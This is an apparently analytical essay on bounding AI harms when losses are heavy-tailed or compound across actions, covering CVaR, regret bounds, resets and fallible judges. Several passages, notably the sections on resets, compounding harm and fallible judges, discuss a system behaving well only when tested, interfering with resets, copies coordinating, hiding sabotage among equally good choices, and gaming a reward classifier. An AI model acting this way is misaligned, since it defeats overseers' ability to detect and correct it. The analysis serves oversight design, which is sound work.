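Risk managers often use Pareto distributions to model losses from earthquakes, hurricanes and wildfires (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022, *An unexpected stochastic dominance*). The choice also has a mathematical basis. If the distribution of the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold settles into a stable shape as the threshold rises, that shape must be generalised Pareto, and the heavy-tailed members of this family all have power-law tails.

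The chance of an extreme harm depends heavily on the tail index a. Policy A did exactly 1 unit of harm in 2% of decisions. Suppose the harm in those decisions instead follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. The chance that a run of 10,000 decisions includes at least one harm above 10,000 units is 0.02% if a is 1.5, 2% if a is 1, and 39% if a is 0.65. In all three cases, most of the harms an overseer would see are small.

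### When the average is infinite

The expected loss is 1 plus the area under x^(−a) from 1 to infinity. If a is above 1, this comes to a/(a − 1). If a is 1 or less, the area is infinite. CVaR has the same boundary. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with v as the VaR,

CVaR = v + (1/q) ∫ x^(−a) dx, from v to infinity.

The VaR is the loss whose chance of being exceeded is q, so v = q^(−1/a). For a above 1, working out the integral gives

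CVaR = v · a/(a − 1).

At q = 1% and a = 1.5, VaR is about 21.5 and CVaR is three times as large, or about 65. At a = 1.1, VaR is about 66 and CVaR is 11 times as large, or about 724. At a = 1, VaR is only 100, but CVaR is infinite.

CVaR can't rank two policies if it is infinite for both. A limit on expected harm doesn't help either, because every policy with infinite CVaR exceeds the limit, however rarely it causes harm.

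### Real harm has a limit

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that no real loss is infinite, since the world has only so much money and so many people. But they argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that imposing a bound can give varying or even misleading results.

A bound does make CVaR finite. If M is the largest possible loss and every loss above M counts as M, the integral stops at M instead of running to infinity. With a = 0.5 and q = 1%, v is 10,000 and

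CVaR = 10,000 + 100 · 2(√M − √10,000) = 200√M − 10,000.

This is 190,000 with a cap of a million and about 6.3 million with a cap of a billion. The table gives the same calculation for other tail indices, all at q = 1%.

| Tail index | VaR | CVaR, no cap | CVaR, cap of 1 million | CVaR, cap of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22 | 65 | 64 | 65 |
| 1.1 | 66 | 724 | 473 | 598 |
| 1 | 100 | infinite | 1,021 | 1,712 |
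| 0.65 | 1,194 | infinite | 34,000 | 401,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | infinite | 190,000 | 6.3 million |

At a = 1.5, the cap hardly affects CVaR. At a = 0.5, CVaR grows with the square root of the cap, so an overseer's 100-fold error in the cap causes about a tenfold error in CVaR. The VaR is the same in every column because both caps lie far above it.

The way of imposing the bound matters too. If the modeller treats losses above a million as impossible and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, CVaR at a = 0.5 is about 91,000, less than half the figure with a cap. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, warn that such corrections often make the results vary greatly with the method. Real harm is bounded, as the objection says, but that helps an overseer only if somebody knows the bound or can enforce one.

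### Measured tail indices

Chen and Wang collect estimates of the tail index from many fields. Cyber losses, probably the closest to what a misused or faulty AI agent might cause, have indices of 0.6 to 0.7, as do losses from nuclear accidents. Frauds detected in companies have an index of 0.65, and cost overruns on information technology projects can have an index of 1 or less. Deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics also have indices below 1.

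Infinite-mean models are thus a serious possibility for some of the harms that concern AI overseers, but the evidence is less firm than the list suggests. A study of more than 40,000 operational losses at banks, such as those from fraud and system failures, found indices between 0.7 and 1.2 in eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but only two significantly so. Chen and colleagues also caution that nobody can be certain that any real data set came from an infinite-mean model. And an index for past cyber losses may not carry over to AI agents, because it describes attacks and failures in systems that people mostly built and ran.

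The Hill estimator is the usual way to measure the tail index a, and it uses only the largest k losses. It divides each of these losses by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of the ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. Analysts typically set k at 1% to 5% of the sample and look for a range of k over which the estimate stays level. For wildfire-fighting costs in Alberta, Canada, the estimate is about 0.85. The method can mislead when losses depend on one another or when the tail is only roughly a power law, and for some data the estimate doesn't stay level over any range of k.

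Estimating the tail index also takes many losses. For a true Pareto tail, the standard error is about a/√k, where a is the index and k is the number of losses in the tail. Showing that an index of 0.95 is below 1 therefore takes about 1,400 tail losses, or about 28,000 losses in total if the tail is the top 5%. CVaR exists only if the index is above 1, and few overseers will have enough incidents to tell 0.95 from 1.05.

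### What a clean record can show

An overseer whose system has never caused a disaster has no losses to analyse, but can still apply the 3/n limit on the disaster rate. If p is the chance of disaster per decision, n independent decisions without one have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ, and the limit is the p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Supporting a disaster rate of at most one in a million per decision takes about three million decisions without a disaster, or 300 runs of 10,000. If the rate were any higher, the probability of seeing at least one disaster in that many decisions would be above 95%. Even then, a run could have a 1% chance of disaster, as with Policy B.

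Good systems will often fail such a test. A system with a true disaster rate of one in two million decisions has only a 22% chance of getting through three million without one. If one disaster occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the overseer needs 4.7 million decisions in total to support the same claim. The calculation also assumes that deployment resembles the test, so it does not cover a fault that appears only in new situations or a system that behaves well because it recognises the test.

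A clean record puts an upper bound on how often disasters are likely to happen, but it contains no information about their size. Records of smaller losses aren't much more help in estimating size when the tail is heavy. With a = 0.5, the largest of 1,000 losses is typically around two million units, and the largest of 10,000 is around 200 million. That one loss adds about 2,000 units to the average in the smaller sample and about 20,000 in the larger one. The average keeps growing as data accumulate, so an overseer who calculates it from past incidents will usually underestimate later losses. When a new loss breaks the record, it has a 50% chance of being at least four times the old record.

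### Estimating CVaR from heavy-tailed data

If a is above 1, CVaR is finite and an overseer can try to estimate it. The obvious estimate is the average of the worst share q of the observed losses, but a single extreme loss can distort it. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2019), in *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards*, limit the distortion by replacing every loss above a level b with b before averaging the worst share q. A low b makes the estimate steady but too low, and raising b enough to remove most of that bias lets extreme losses distort the estimate again.

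They prove that for n independent losses, the chance that the estimate is wrong by Δ or more is at most

6 · exp(−nqΔ²/(48b²)),

if b is large enough. It must exceed the VaR, and it must also exceed

(2B/(Δq))^(1/(p − 1)),

where p is some power above 1 for which the average of |X|^p is finite, and B is an upper limit on that average. The second condition keeps the bias below Δ/2.

An overseer normally knows neither p nor B. Kagrecha and colleagues therefore let b grow as n raised to a power below 1/2, so that it eventually becomes large enough whatever p and B are. Their algorithms need no information about the losses in advance, but the guarantee starts only at a sample size that depends on the unknown p and B, so the overseer can't tell whether it applies yet. The method still assumes that the loss raised to some power above 1 has a finite average, which for a Pareto distribution means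 that a is above 1. If a is 1 or less, there is no finite CVaR to estimate, and the estimate rises without limit as b does.

Even when CVaR is finite, estimating it can require a very large number of losses. If a = 1.5, q = 1%, and the estimate must be within 10% of the true CVaR with 95% confidence, the theorem requires b to be about 3.6 million and n about seven quadrillion, even with the most favourable choice of p. These requirements are very conservative. Someone who knew the distribution could set b at about 3,800, and a normal approximation suggests that about 800,000 losses would then be enough, but each of those losses is a harmful event.

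Assuming more about the tail reduces the data a learner needs, but the learner can fail if the assumptions are wrong. *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2020) studies a learner that has T trials to find the arm with the best combination of mean and CVaR. An algorithm given correct limits on the tails can make its probability of error fall exponentially in T, but if the limits are wrong, that probability may never go to zero. An algorithm that works for every distribution with a finite average of some power above 1 avoids this failure, but it can't guarantee an exponential fall when the best arm has a power-law tail. The paper's algorithms come close to an exponential fall, with a probability of error of order exp(−γT^(1−s)), where γ depends on the arms and the designer can make s arbitrarily small. However, with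 a smaller s, the guarantee holds only for larger T. For an overseer, the slower rate seems acceptable, since assumptions about the tail are likely to be wrong when disasters are rare.

VaR is much easier to estimate because it depends on how many losses exceed a level, not on how large they are. With 10,000 independent losses and q = 1%, the true VaR lies between the 120th and 80th largest losses with about 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the tail. For a = 0.5, this interval typically runs from about 7,000 to 16,000, and the true VaR is 10,000.

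### Spreading risk can make it worse

Investors and insurers usually reduce risk by spreading it. An organisation might do the same with AI, for example by giving half its work to each of two unrelated models. Suppose a fault causes a loss of X if the faulty model does all the work, and X/2 if it does half. If the two models' losses are independent and have the same finite mean, splitting the work leaves the expected total loss unchanged and makes the total less variable.

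For Pareto losses with a tail index of 1 or less, Chen and colleagues prove the reverse. If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent losses with the same distribution as X, and the shares θ₁, …, θₙ are positive and add up to 1, then

P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) > P(X > x) for every x above 1.

The spread-out portfolio is more likely to lose more than any given amount, so anyone who prefers smaller losses should put everything in one place.

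Spreading a risk over n equal shares creates n chances of a large loss, but each loss has to be n times as large to do the same damage, which makes it n^(−a) times as likely. The chance of exceeding a high level therefore changes by a factor of about n^(1−a). With 100 shares, that chance falls to a hundredth of its original value if a = 2, but rises tenfold if a = 0.5.

At a = 1 the two effects nearly cancel, and a short argument shows why spreading still loses. Take two equal shares. Each loss is at least 1, so the average reaches x whenever either loss reaches 2x − 1. The chance of this is

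1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

This is greater than 1/x, the chance that a single loss exceeds x, whenever x is above 1. The difference is small. At x = 100, the chance rises from 1% to about 1.03%.

The theorem also covers losses that occur only if some rare event happens first, as in most catastrophes, and losses that tend to be small when others are large. Its conclusion never holds for independent losses with a finite mean, unless they are constant. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) shows that spreading independent risks always makes losses more likely to exceed very low levels, because more of the risks can go wrong. The infinite-mean case is an extreme form of this effect, which extends to every loss level when the tails are heavy enough.

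For losses with different distributions, Vincent also compares the spread-out portfolio with one that puts everything on a single risk chosen at random. The random choice does better at every level if shrinking each loss to any fraction θ of its size leaves it at least θ times as likely as before to exceed any given level. Pareto losses with an index of 1 or less satisfy this condition.

*Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) extends the result for VaR. For independent Pareto losses whose tail indices may differ but are all 1 or less, the VaR of the total exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs at every q. With indices of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the separate VaRs at q = 1% add up to about 1,200, but the VaR of the total is above 1,500. An allocation that minimises VaR therefore puts everything on the single loss with the lowest VaR. But for some other infinite-mean losses,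 such as those that take the values 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an uneven split can have a lower VaR than a single loss at some values of q.

### Does the ordering decide the answer?

These results compare losses by stochastic dominance, the principle from which Tarsney derived a threshold. Côté and Wang (2026), in *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, point out that convex order still favours spreading. In convex order, one loss is riskier than another if its average is at least as high under every convex function, meaning every function that gives extra weight to extremes. With finite means, the riskier loss varies more widely around the same average.

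Côté and Wang trace the conflict to a change in what variation means. When the mean is infinite, a loss that stays further from it can be smaller, so deviating from the mean is desirable. They concede that most people would probably agree that preferences should follow stochastic dominance. Convex order gives little reason to depart from stochastic dominance here, because every increasing convex function of an unbounded infinite-mean loss has an infinite average, so the averages being compared are both infinite.

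The choice of criterion matters more when losses are capped. Chen and colleagues prove that spreading still raises the chance of exceeding any given loss up to a certain level. With two equal shares and a cap of a million on each full-sized loss, that level is 500,000. Total losses can exceed it only if both models fail badly, which is far less likely than one failure.

For a = 0.5 and q = 1%, splitting the work between two models doubles the VaR from 10,000 to about 20,000. But it lowers CVaR from 190,000 to about 180,000 and cuts the chance of losing the full million from one in a thousand to one in a million. An overseer who mainly fears losing everything should therefore use two models, while an overseer who wants to keep losses below 20,000 should use only one. Both conclusions assume that the models fail independently, because splitting the work doesn't help if both have the same fault.

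### Criteria that still work

VaR is finite for every tail index, so an overseer can always use it to rank policies. But as with repeated runs of Policy B, an overseer who approves systems one at a time can miss most of the risk. Two independent systems with a = 0.5, each with a VaR of 10,000 at full size, have a joint VaR of about 40,000. A hundred of them have a joint VaR of about 100 million. An overseer who uses VaR therefore has to calculate it for all the systems in operation together.

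An overseer can also take some account of severity by averaging the losses in a band, such as those in the worst 1% but not the worst 0.1%. For a = 0.5, this average is 100,000. Chen and Wang list this measure, range value at risk, among those suitable for infinite-mean losses, but it leaves out the largest losses, which an overseer of dangerous systems worries about most.

A chance constraint, such as the cap on the chance of a disaster that excluded Policy B, works with any tail because a probability can't be infinite. It is also easier than VaR to divide among several systems. If ten systems together do more than a million units of harm, at least one of them must have done more than 100,000. An overseer who wants at most a 0.1% chance of total harm above a million can therefore allow each system a 0.01% chance of exceeding 100,000. This holds even if the systems fail together, provided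 that the total harm is the sum of their individual harms. But such small chances are hard to verify, because supporting 0.01% for one system by testing alone takes about 30,000 runs in which it never exceeds 100,000 units.

Limits on exposure reduce harm rather than measure it. They can cap how much money an agent can move, how many machines it can reach, or how many customers get an update before anyone checks it. Such a limit supplies the cap that CVaR and the regret bounds require. With a = 0.5, lowering an enforced cap from a million units to 10,000 reduces CVaR from 190,000 to 10,000, and CVaR can't exceed 10,000 even if the estimate of a is wrong. But the limit has to hold when every other safeguard has failed. A spending limit that a bank enforces may meet this requirement, but one in a settings file that the agent can edit does not.

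## Harms that compound across actions

An overseer can divide a limit on total harm among ten systems only if the total equals the sum of the harms each system would cause alone, and often it doesn't. A leaked list that links names to patient numbers may do little damage, and so may a leaked list that links patient numbers to diagnoses, but anyone with both can look up a person's illness. An AI agent can cause this kind of harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. A guarantee based on scoring each decision separately may not count such harm at all.

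### Two forms of superadditive harm

Let h(S) be the harm that a set S of actions causes together. Harm is superadditive if, for any sets A and B with no action in common,

h(A ∪ B) ≥ h(A) + h(B),

and the left side is strictly larger for at least some sets. In the simplest form, only the number n of bad acts matters, and

h(n) = n^p, with p above 1.

The exponent p is about 2 when every pair of bad acts does harm, because n acts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Leaked lists are an example, since anyone can match them against each other. With p = 2, ten bad acts do 100 units of harm and a hundred do 10,000.

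In another form, no harm occurs until a system has met all of, say, 100 preconditions, and then a disaster causes 10,000 units of harm. If the system stops after meeting 99, the total harm is zero.

Superadditive harm is different from a superadditive risk measure. The VaR of two runs of Policy B exceeds the sum of their separate VaRs, even though the harms simply add up. Harm can compound without any randomness. When p is 2, two bad acts do 4 units of harm instead of 2 whichever risk measure the overseer uses, so switching from VaR to CVaR doesn't stop the compounding.

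### From the number of mistakes to the amount of harm

Suppose n bad acts cause n^p units of harm, but an overseer counts each as a loss of 1. If the benchmark commits none, regret equals n. A learner that commits at most about √T bad acts over T decisions then causes total harm of at most about T^(p/2), or T^(p/2 − 1) per decision. The per-decision limit goes to zero only if p is below 2. With p = 1.5, it falls from 0.1 units over 10,000 decisions to 0.03 over a million. With p = 2, it stays at 1 unit, and with p = 3, it rises from 100 to 1,000.

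The result is worse if the guarantee covers only the average number of mistakes. A learner that makes T mistakes in one in every √T runs, and none in the others, also averages √T mistakes. Its expected harm is T^p/√T, and expected harm per decision goes to zero only if p is below 1.5.

For a bandit learner that minimises average regret, the expected number of mistakes is logarithmic, but the chance of more than x mistakes is about 1/x. Expected harm is

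E[n^p] = ∫ p·x^(p−1) · P(n > x) dx.

Substituting 1/x and integrating up to T gives a value of order T^(p−1). Fan and Glynn prove the matching lower bound for powers of regret. Since n can't exceed T, n^p is at most T^(p−1) times n, so expected harm is at most of order T^(p−1) ln T. Harm per decision therefore goes to zero for p below 2, but at p = 2 it no longer falls as any power of T.

If the 1/x law held exactly over 10,000 decisions, the learner would make about ten mistakes on average. With p = 2, the expected harm would be about 20,000 units, whereas squaring the average number of mistakes would give only about 100. Half of the expected harm would come from the one run in 10,000 in which every decision is a mistake. Compounding also makes the tail heavier. The harm from n mistakes, n², exceeds y only when n exceeds √y, which has a probability of about y^(−1/2), so a tail index of 1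 for mistakes becomes 0.5 for harm. CVaR then depends mostly on the largest harm a run can do.

Exploring 1+b times as much changes the tail to x^(−(1+b)) and, if p exceeds 1+b, expected harm to about T^(p−1−b). It also makes an ordinary run more harmful, since doubling the mistakes quadruples the harm when p is 2, but the added harm grows only as a power of ln T. The table also includes the light-tailed learners of Simchi-Levi and colleagues. Its rates follow from the regret theorems and the assumption that harm is n^p, and they omit constants and logarithms.

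| Guarantee on the number of mistakes, n | Growth of expected harm | Harm per decision goes to zero if |
|---|---|---|
| n never exceeds about √T | T^(p/2) | p < 2 |
| n averages about √T | up to T^(p−1/2) | p < 1.5 |
| n averages about ln T, with P(n > x) ≈ 1/x | T^(p−1) | p < 2 |
| The same learner with 1+b times the exploration | T^(p−1−b), if p > 1+b | p < 2+b |
| n averages about T^β, with a light tail | T^(βp) | p < 1/β |

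An overseer who expects harm to compound should therefore accept more mistakes on average in exchange for fewer runs with a great many.

For the 100 preconditions, these rates apply only if the overseer recognises each step as a mistake. A loss function that scores acts by their immediate harm gives the first 99 steps a loss of zero, so they add nothing to regret. Even if the overseer counts every step, a learner that makes √T mistakes in T decisions will make 100 in its first 10,000. Those 100 are enough to meet every precondition if the system chooses its mistakes deliberately. If its mistakes met preconditions at random, many would repeat a step already taken, so it would need about 519 mistakes, or about 270,000 decisions.

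### Charging each act for the harm it adds

One repair is to charge each act for the harm it adds, given everything the system has already done. If Sₜ is the set of actions up to step t, the charge is

h(Sₜ) − h(Sₜ₋₁).

The intermediate terms cancel when the charges are added, so the sum is the total harm. With h(n) = n², the first bad act adds a charge of 1 unit, the second 3, and the hundredth 199, and all hundred charges add up to 10,000. A harm ledger could use these charges instead of assessing each action separately.

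Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting already works this way, because it compares outputs at step t given the history up to that point. Compounding harm therefore increases ρ, the largest loss from one decision. In the example with 100 preconditions, the last step causes a loss of 10,000 units, so the permitted gap of ρ√T is a million units over 10,000 decisions, or 100 times the loss from the disaster. With h(n) = n^p, the largest loss from one decision is about pT^(p−1), which gives a permitted gap of order T^(p−1/2). The losses from each decision add up exactly to the total harm, but the guarantee is no better than one for the average number of mistakes.

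The overseer could instead penalise each new precondition by 100 units. The penalties would still add up to 10,000 when the disaster happened, and ρ would fall to 100. The permitted gap over 10,000 decisions would then be 10,000 units, which is still enough for one disaster. This method also requires someone to know the list of preconditions, and it penalises harmless work, since a system that met 40 preconditions during ordinary tasks would receive a penalty of 4,000 units without doing any damage.

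*Online Learning with Vector Costs and Bandits with Knapsacks* (2020) includes a method for load balancing, where the aim is to keep the accumulated load on several resources low. At each step, the method scores an action by its marginal effect, which is how fast a smooth measure of the overall load would rise from its present level. An ordinary no-regret learner uses these scores as its losses, so it has to handle losses that depend on its own past choices. The proof also has to account for the benchmark's past, because regret is calculated by scoring the benchmark's actions at the loads the learner has built up, and the benchmark would have built up different loads.

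### Policy regret

The same difficulty affects any guarantee about harm that depends on history. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning in this case. If ℓₜ depends on all actions up to round t, and y is the best fixed action, then

Ordinary regret = Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

Policy regret = Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(y, …, y).

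Ordinary regret compares the learner's action in each round with a fixed alternative action y but keeps the learner's earlier actions unchanged, so the total describes a sequence of events that could never occur. Policy regret uses the history that would have resulted from choosing y all along. Suppose an agent leaks a password in its first round, and intruders then do one unit of harm in every later round whatever the agent does. Its ordinary regret for the later rounds is zero, because no action would have helped by then, but its policy regret grows by 1 each round. A learner can also lower its ordinary regret by making every alternative look as bad as its own choice.

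This example is the core of an impossibility proof. For any learner, an adversary can pick an action that the learner takes in the first round with probability P above zero, and set the loss to 1 in every later round if the learner does take it. The learner's expected loss is then P(T − 1), whereas always taking any other action incurs no loss. With two actions, one of them always has P of at least one half. So if an action can affect losses in every later round, no learner can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than T.

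Low policy regret doesn't imply low ordinary regret either. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz et al., 2018) describes a game in which a player earns ½ for repeating the action of the past two rounds and 1 for switching after two equal actions. If the past two actions differ, the player earns nothing. Every switch that earns 1 is followed by a round that earns 0, so no plan does better in the long run than repeating one action forever. Yet that plan has an ordinary regret of about T/2, because switching in any single round would have earned 1 instead of ½. An overseer who trained a system to reduce ordinary regret here would penalise the best available plan.

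The conflict disappears when both players in a game use no-regret algorithms that respond only slightly to changes in a few recent moves. A market or a user with stable habits may behave this way, but an intruder who waits for one leaked password does not.

### A past that stops mattering

Policy regret becomes manageable if each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues show how to adapt an existing learner to this case:

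1. Divide the run into batches that are longer than m rounds.
2. Let the learner choose one action per batch and repeat it throughout.
3. Report the average loss of the batch to the learner as if it were the loss of a single round.

Only the first m rounds of a batch depend on choices from earlier batches, so longer batches reduce the distortion but give the learner fewer chances to adapt. For a bandit learner, the best balance gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. With two actions, a memory of ten rounds and a horizon of a million rounds, the best batch length is about 345 rounds, and the regret bound is about 0.09 per round. The method requires the system to repeat a possibly harmful action hundreds of times, so it suits harm that compounds slowly, such as wear on a machine.

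The influence of the past can also fade gradually. Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022), in *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, measure this by a memory capacity

H = Σ k·aₖ,

where aₖ is the influence that a decision still has after k rounds. For convex losses, they prove a policy regret of order √(HT), leaving out factors for how steep the losses are, and show that no learner can do better in the worst case. If 90% of the influence remains from each round to the next, H is 90. If 99% remains, H is 9,900, and over 10,000 rounds √(HT) is about as large as the number of rounds. Irreparable harm never fades, so H is infinite and the bound is empty. The learner also has to know in advance how the influence fades.

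The choice of benchmark matters as much as accounting for past actions. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) gives an example with two actions, each of which causes a loss of 1 if the system also took it in the previous round and no loss otherwise. A system that repeats one action for T rounds loses T − 1, yet it has no regret against the best fixed action, because both are equally bad when repeated. Alternating between them causes no loss. Malik and colleagues therefore compare the system with every possible sequence of actions.

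Useful regret bounds are possible if the loss from an action depends only on how often the learner took that action in the last m rounds, including the current one. With K actions over T rounds, a learner can achieve regret of order mK√T, ignoring logarithms, and no learner can beat order √(mKT). For two actions, a window of ten rounds and 10,000 rounds in total, these figures are 2,000 and about 450. If the loss can instead depend on the exact order of the last m actions, the number of rounds needed for learning grows as 2^m, because there may be only one sequence that avoids losses, and the learner doesn't know which it is. For m = 30, that is about a billion rounds. An overseer therefore can't rely on trial and error to find safe sequences of actions, even if every trial is harmless.

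### Costs that depend on accumulated totals

Sometimes harm depends only on the totals, not on the order of the actions. *Online Learning for Global Cost Functions*, by Even-Dar, Kleinberg and colleagues, studies a learner that divides work among k machines and then sees how much load the work puts on each. The cost for the whole run is a function of the average loads, such as the load on the busiest machine, and the benchmark is the best fixed division. If one machine always takes 2 units of load for a job and the other takes 1, a learner that minimises the sum of the loads sends everything to the second machine, which then has an average load of 1. Sending a third of the work to the first machine reduces the average load on the busiest machine to ⅔.

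Average regret goes to zero at a rate of √(k/T) if the cost is convex and the lowest achievable cost is a concave function of the loads. The load on the busiest machine meets both conditions. Liu, Hatano and Takimoto (2020), in *Improved algorithms for online load balancing*, give a polynomial-time method for this cost that matches the best known bound.

In load balancing, however, spreading the work reduces the cost, whereas compounding harm gets worse when different ingredients come together. Even-Dar and colleagues also consider costs of this kind. One of them, for two loads x and y, is

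(√x + √y)² = x + y + 2√(xy).

The last term is the extra harm from having both, as with the sleeping pill and the drinks. A load of 0.5 on one alternative has a cost of 0.5, but a load of 0.25 on each has a total cost of 1. The best fixed plan uses only one alternative, but a learner that discovers it started with the worse one and switches has used both. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that average regret doesn't go to zero for a wide class of concave costs that includes this one.

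Their positive result doesn't cover the example with 100 preconditions either, because a harm that jumps from zero to 10,000 units isn't convex. When harm is the pth power of a total rather than an average, the excess harm can be of order T^(p−1/2) even if average regret vanishes, which is the same rate as for marginal charges.

### Limits on single decisions, runs and bad acts

Two policies with the same rate of bad acts can do very different amounts of compounding harm. Policy C has an independent 1% chance of committing a bad act at each of the 10,000 decisions in a run. Policy D commits one at every decision in 1% of its runs and none in the other runs. Harm is n², where n is the number of bad acts in a run, and the CVaR figures use q = 1%.

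| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad acts per run | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR of one decision, scoring each bad act as 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm per run | about 10,100 | 1,000,000 |
| CVaR of total harm per run | about 16,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Harm if the overseer stops the run after 50 bad acts | at most 2,500 | at most 2,500 |

Per-decision CVaR can't distinguish the policies because it ignores how bad acts combine, but CVaR of run totals can. The CVaR of n, the number of bad acts per run, is about 127 for Policy C and 10,000 for Policy D. This is enough to rank them, but it understates the difference in harm. D's CVaR is about 79 times C's for n and more than 6,000 times C's for n². Estimating either CVaR for D takes hundreds of runs, since 99 in 100 do no harm.

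A hard cap of m bad acts limits harm to h(m) without any estimate of probabilities. With a cap of 50, Policy C loses about half its useful work, because it reaches 50 bad acts halfway through a typical run. But the overseer has to recognise bad acts as they happen. If a monitor catches only half of them, the system will have committed about 100 by the time the monitor counts 50, and the harm will be about 10,000 units instead of 2,500. In the example with preconditions, a cap of 99 prevents the disaster if the monitor recognises every step, but a monitor that never recognises one kind of step could let a system finish all 100.

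A cap also has to cover all copies whose acts can combine. A hundred copies that each commit ten bad acts do 10,000 units of harm if the acts of different copies don't combine, and a million if they do.

### Resets

A reset is supposed to stop bad acts from accumulating. If a system commits n bad acts, spread evenly over B periods with a reset after each, the harm is

B · (n/B)^p = n^p / B^(p−1).

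With p = 2 and 100 bad acts spread evenly over ten periods, total harm is 1,000 units instead of 10,000. If all 100 fall in the same period, the resets don't help, so an overseer needs to cap bad acts in each period as well as over the whole run. With a cap on each period, total harm grows only in proportion to the number of periods.

Buhl and colleagues rely on resets when they argue that an AI research agent can't commit enough bad actions to carry out sabotage. If an agent takes 1,000 actions between resets, and each action independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an error, the chance that at least one of ten periods contains ten or more errors is about one in a million. But if errors accumulate across all ten periods, the chance of at least ten errors in the 10,000 actions is 54%.

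Buhl and colleagues give two ways in which isolation could fail. The agent might interfere with the reset, or separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they are based on the same underlying system. The agent's papers can also link its work across resets, because resetting the datacentre doesn't erase them and developers may give a new copy tasks that build on earlier results. A misleading statement in one paper can then combine with a misleading statement in the next. For this risk, Buhl and colleagues suggest measures against suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods.

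Debate about a finished paper might also miss statements that are true but subtly misleading. Debating the agent's individual actions would help somewhat, but Buhl and colleagues think errors that are harmful only when they add up may need other methods. They mention ideas for "unexploitable search".

Many tasks have several good solutions, and a misaligned system could always pick the one that serves a hidden aim. Suppose a system makes 100 choices between two equally good options, and one option in each pair meets a precondition for disaster. A system that selects for the disaster can meet all 100 preconditions without ever giving a poor answer. If it had to choose at random, the chance of meeting all 100 would be less than one in 10³⁰. Unexploitable search would give the system an incentive to choose randomly among good solutions, so that no hidden aim could guide its choices. But the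 variation has to affect what matters, since a system that writes programs could choose variable names at random and still put the same security flaw in every program.

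## When a fallible judge scores the harm

The calculations so far assumed either that the harm from each decision is known or that a mentor already acts safely. In oversight, the harm score usually comes from a person, a trained model or a debate between AI systems, and any of these can be wrong. A low error rate keeps average harm low, but it gives much weaker assurance about the worst cases, especially once developers train a system to earn good scores.

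### From an error rate to a tail bound

Suppose a judge lets a harmful action through in at most a share ε of decisions, which is the kind of limit the debate safety case aims for. Each of these errors does at most H units of harm, and all other decisions do none. Expected harm per decision is then at most εH. Setting the threshold c to zero in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a CVaR of at most εH/q, and no decision can do more than H, so

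CVaR ≤ min(1, ε/q) · H.

The ratio ε/q is the largest share of the tail that can be errors. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.01H for the worst 10% of decisions, 0.1H for the worst 1%, and H for the worst 0.1%. For any smaller tail the bound is still H, which the overseer knew without measuring anything. No tighter bound follows from ε and H alone, because every error might do the full harm H.

If a judge errs independently with probability ε on each decision, the chance that it makes no errors in a run of T decisions is (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.001 and 10,000 decisions, this chance is about 0.005%, and a run contains ten errors on average. If a single error is enough to cause a catastrophe, even an error rate of one in a million leaves about a 1% chance of catastrophe per run, as with Policy B.

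Errors that share a cause can cluster in a few runs, like the bad acts of Policy D. If harms add up and each error does H units of harm, the CVaR of a run's total harm at q = 1% is about 19H when errors are independent, and 1,000H when a judge with the same ε makes all its errors in one run out of 1,000.

The error rate also depends on how strongly the system optimises for the score. Suppose a judge overrates one answer in a thousand, and overrated answers score higher than all others. A system that gives its first answer submits an overrated one 0.1% of the time. A system that writes 1,000 independent answers and submits the one with the highest score does so 63% of the time. An error rate measured before training may therefore be far too low afterwards. To measure it again, developers need a second judge who can recognise the first judge's errors.

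### Fine-tuning on the worst answers

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual objective is the average score, so many good answers can offset a terrible one. Risk-averse versions replace the average but still use the reward model's scores.

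*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) is an early example. In each training step, the model completes a batch of prompts, a fixed reward model scores the completions, and only the lowest-scoring share q affects the update. The researchers start with the full batch and gradually reduce q, because a model trained only on its failures never learns what a good completion looks like.

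They tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two small, older models, which had to finish film reviews positively and internet comments without toxicity. On the most negative review prompts, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. On the most toxic prompts from one set of comments, the average non-toxicity score was 1.69 after ordinary RLHF and 2.06 after risk-averse RLHF. The risk-averse model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text. The sentiment and non-toxicity scores are averages over difficult prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst completion of a given prompt can be.

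In one published sample, the prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved", and the classifier gives this a positive score even though the review no longer makes sense. The model has learned to produce positive words, which is what the classifier measures.

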